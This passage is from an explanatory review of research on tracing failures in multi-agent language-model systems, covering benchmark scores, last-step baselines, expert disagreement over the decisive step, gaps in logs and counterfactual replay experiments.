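|---|---|---|---|
| Short, automatically assembled teams | 25.5% | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 66.7% (Opus 5) |
| Long, Magentic-One | 8.8% | 39.3% (Opus 4.8) | 82.1% (Opus 5) |

The 2025 column gives the benchmark's original results as cited by Naagarajan and Streif (2026) in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. A random guess would find the right step 11% of the time in a nine-step run and 3% in a 29-step run, the average lengths of the two kinds of run.

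The improvement is large, but the exact figures are uncertain. The percentages imply that Zheng and colleagues tested about 63 short runs and 28 long ones, roughly half the benchmark. On the long runs, Opus 4.8 would then lead Opus 5 in naming the step by a single run.

Zheng and colleagues also found that small models might contain more information about the error than their answers show. A 7-billion-parameter model identified the right step in at most 14.3% of the short runs, whereas a probe of the model's internal values found it in 47.6%. They call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. That term may overstate what the model knows, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and could have learned where in a log the labelled step tends to fall.

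Naagarajan and Streif built a benchmark of customer-service agents that fail without any error message. A rule that always picked the last step as the point of failure, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents had given up while the task was still possible, and by convention the label for such failures falls near the end. Replay could confirm which step put the goal out of reach in only 66 of the 596 failures, and on those the rule did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that ignores the record's content. By that measure, the methods they tested gained nothing on the give-up failures, though several published systems kept a clear lead on other test sets.

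High scores on one test set are therefore weak evidence of performance on another. *AgentTrace* (2026), which builds a graph of causal links between steps, ranked the correct step first in 90% to 100% of cases in each of its eight test domains. The language model it was compared with made 173 mistakes, and in 82 of them it named the step where the error became visible instead of the step where it began. Engineers who work backwards from a crash can make the same mistake by blaming planning or control for an error that began in recognition.

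### Disagreement about the decisive step

An investigator can compare an agent's reading with the true position of a cyclist in a driving simulator, or with the number on a stock page, and say for certain whether the reading was wrong. It is much harder to say what a planning agent should have written, because many plans could have worked.

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs from the same kinds of systems as Who&When. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three agreed on only 16.2%, and only one expert marked 56.1%. In one example, the blame depended on whether the analyst thought the agents should have searched the web first or could reasonably have started by writing code.

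In and colleagues conclude that trying to trace a failure to a single decisive step is often a mistake, and that language models appear to be poor at tracing failures mainly because benchmarks require them to name one such step. They asked each model three times and compared its ranking of steps with a ranking based on expert votes. All the models did better than random ranking, most by a wide margin.

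The objection to single labels is a good one, but the experts disagreed partly because they could mark as many steps as they liked. Two experts may agree on the worst mistake and differ on the minor ones. A step with only one vote may also be the result of that expert's careless reading rather than vague standards.

A failure can also lack a decisive step as Who&When defines it. In 34 of their 95 runs, Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure. If either fault alone was enough to ruin the answer, correcting one step would not have saved the run. In 37 of the 88 runs they took from Who&When, they also placed the origin of the error earlier than the benchmark's decisive step. Usually the plan already contained a false assumption, and the labelled step acted on it. In the stock example, the buyer likewise acts on the reader's error, and correcting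 either one would prevent the unnecessary order.

### Logs that leave things out

An agent's log can be incomplete, even though a person can read it far more easily than a driving system's thousands of numerical messages. Wang and colleagues noticed while studying the Who&When benchmark that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs had ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of them, the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark's labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25. Those labels may still be right, since an earlier mistake could already have made failure inevitable, but nobody can tell from the log whether the agents would have recovered.

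The software between an agent and its tools can also change a command before it reaches the tool. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) points out that the log doesn't show what each piece of that software received. When a language model read the logs of 102 failures, it attributed 97 to the agent's model, including many that the software had caused. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites evidence from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) that full execution traces and reproducible environments improve diagnosis.

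### Re-running the chain

Finding an error in the log doesn't establish that it caused the failure. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also found errors in 36.9% of successful runs. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) therefore argues that investigators should restart the same agent from the same saved state and change only the suspected cause.

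Replaying an agent run is easier than re-running a car crash because it requires no physical reconstruction. Researchers can also use replay to create failures with a known cause. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting one error. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the dataset includes only errors that turned success into failure, among them misperceptions in text, images and video. Its labels for the cause of each failure are much more reliable than labels based only on reading the record of a run, though inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in the dataset still have more than one acceptable answer.

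Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, used the same approach to test whether an error can still be traced after later steps have reacted to it. Their agents answered questions that needed several searches in a row. The researchers changed one fact in a document that a search had returned, let the agent continue, and then used four methods to try to identify which search's results contained the false fact. The table covers 51 failures in which the false fact was in the second search's results.

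| Method | Found the right search |
|---|---|
| Pick the first search whose documents lack the final answer | 0% |
| Have a language model read the log | 49% |
| Repair one search and keep the others as recorded | 59% |
| Repair one search and let the agent redo the later ones | 14% |

The difference between 49% and 59% could be due to chance. All four methods also had the correct answer to the question, which a real investigator may not have.

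The last method is the closest to a real counterfactual, but it did badly, probably because of the order of its tests. It started by repairing the first search. When the agent then repeated the second search, it could retrieve a clean document instead of the altered one, so the failure disappeared and the method wrongly identified the first search as the cause.

Agents also vary more between runs than a well-controlled driving simulator does, because a language model usually picks each word partly at random and a web page may have changed since the failure. *ReplayRCA* cites a set of failures in which rerunning the agents, with no diagnosis, fixed 6.9%. If a correction fixed 20% of those failures, about a third of its apparent success could be luck. *ReplayRCA* therefore compares each corrected run with a "placebo" run that restarts from the same point with the original action.

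Restoring the starting point can be difficult when an agent has acted on the outside world. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that an agent restored to an earlier state can repeat completed actions, including payments. In the stock example, the company might receive another 36 boxes if it re-ran its buyer on the live website to find the error.
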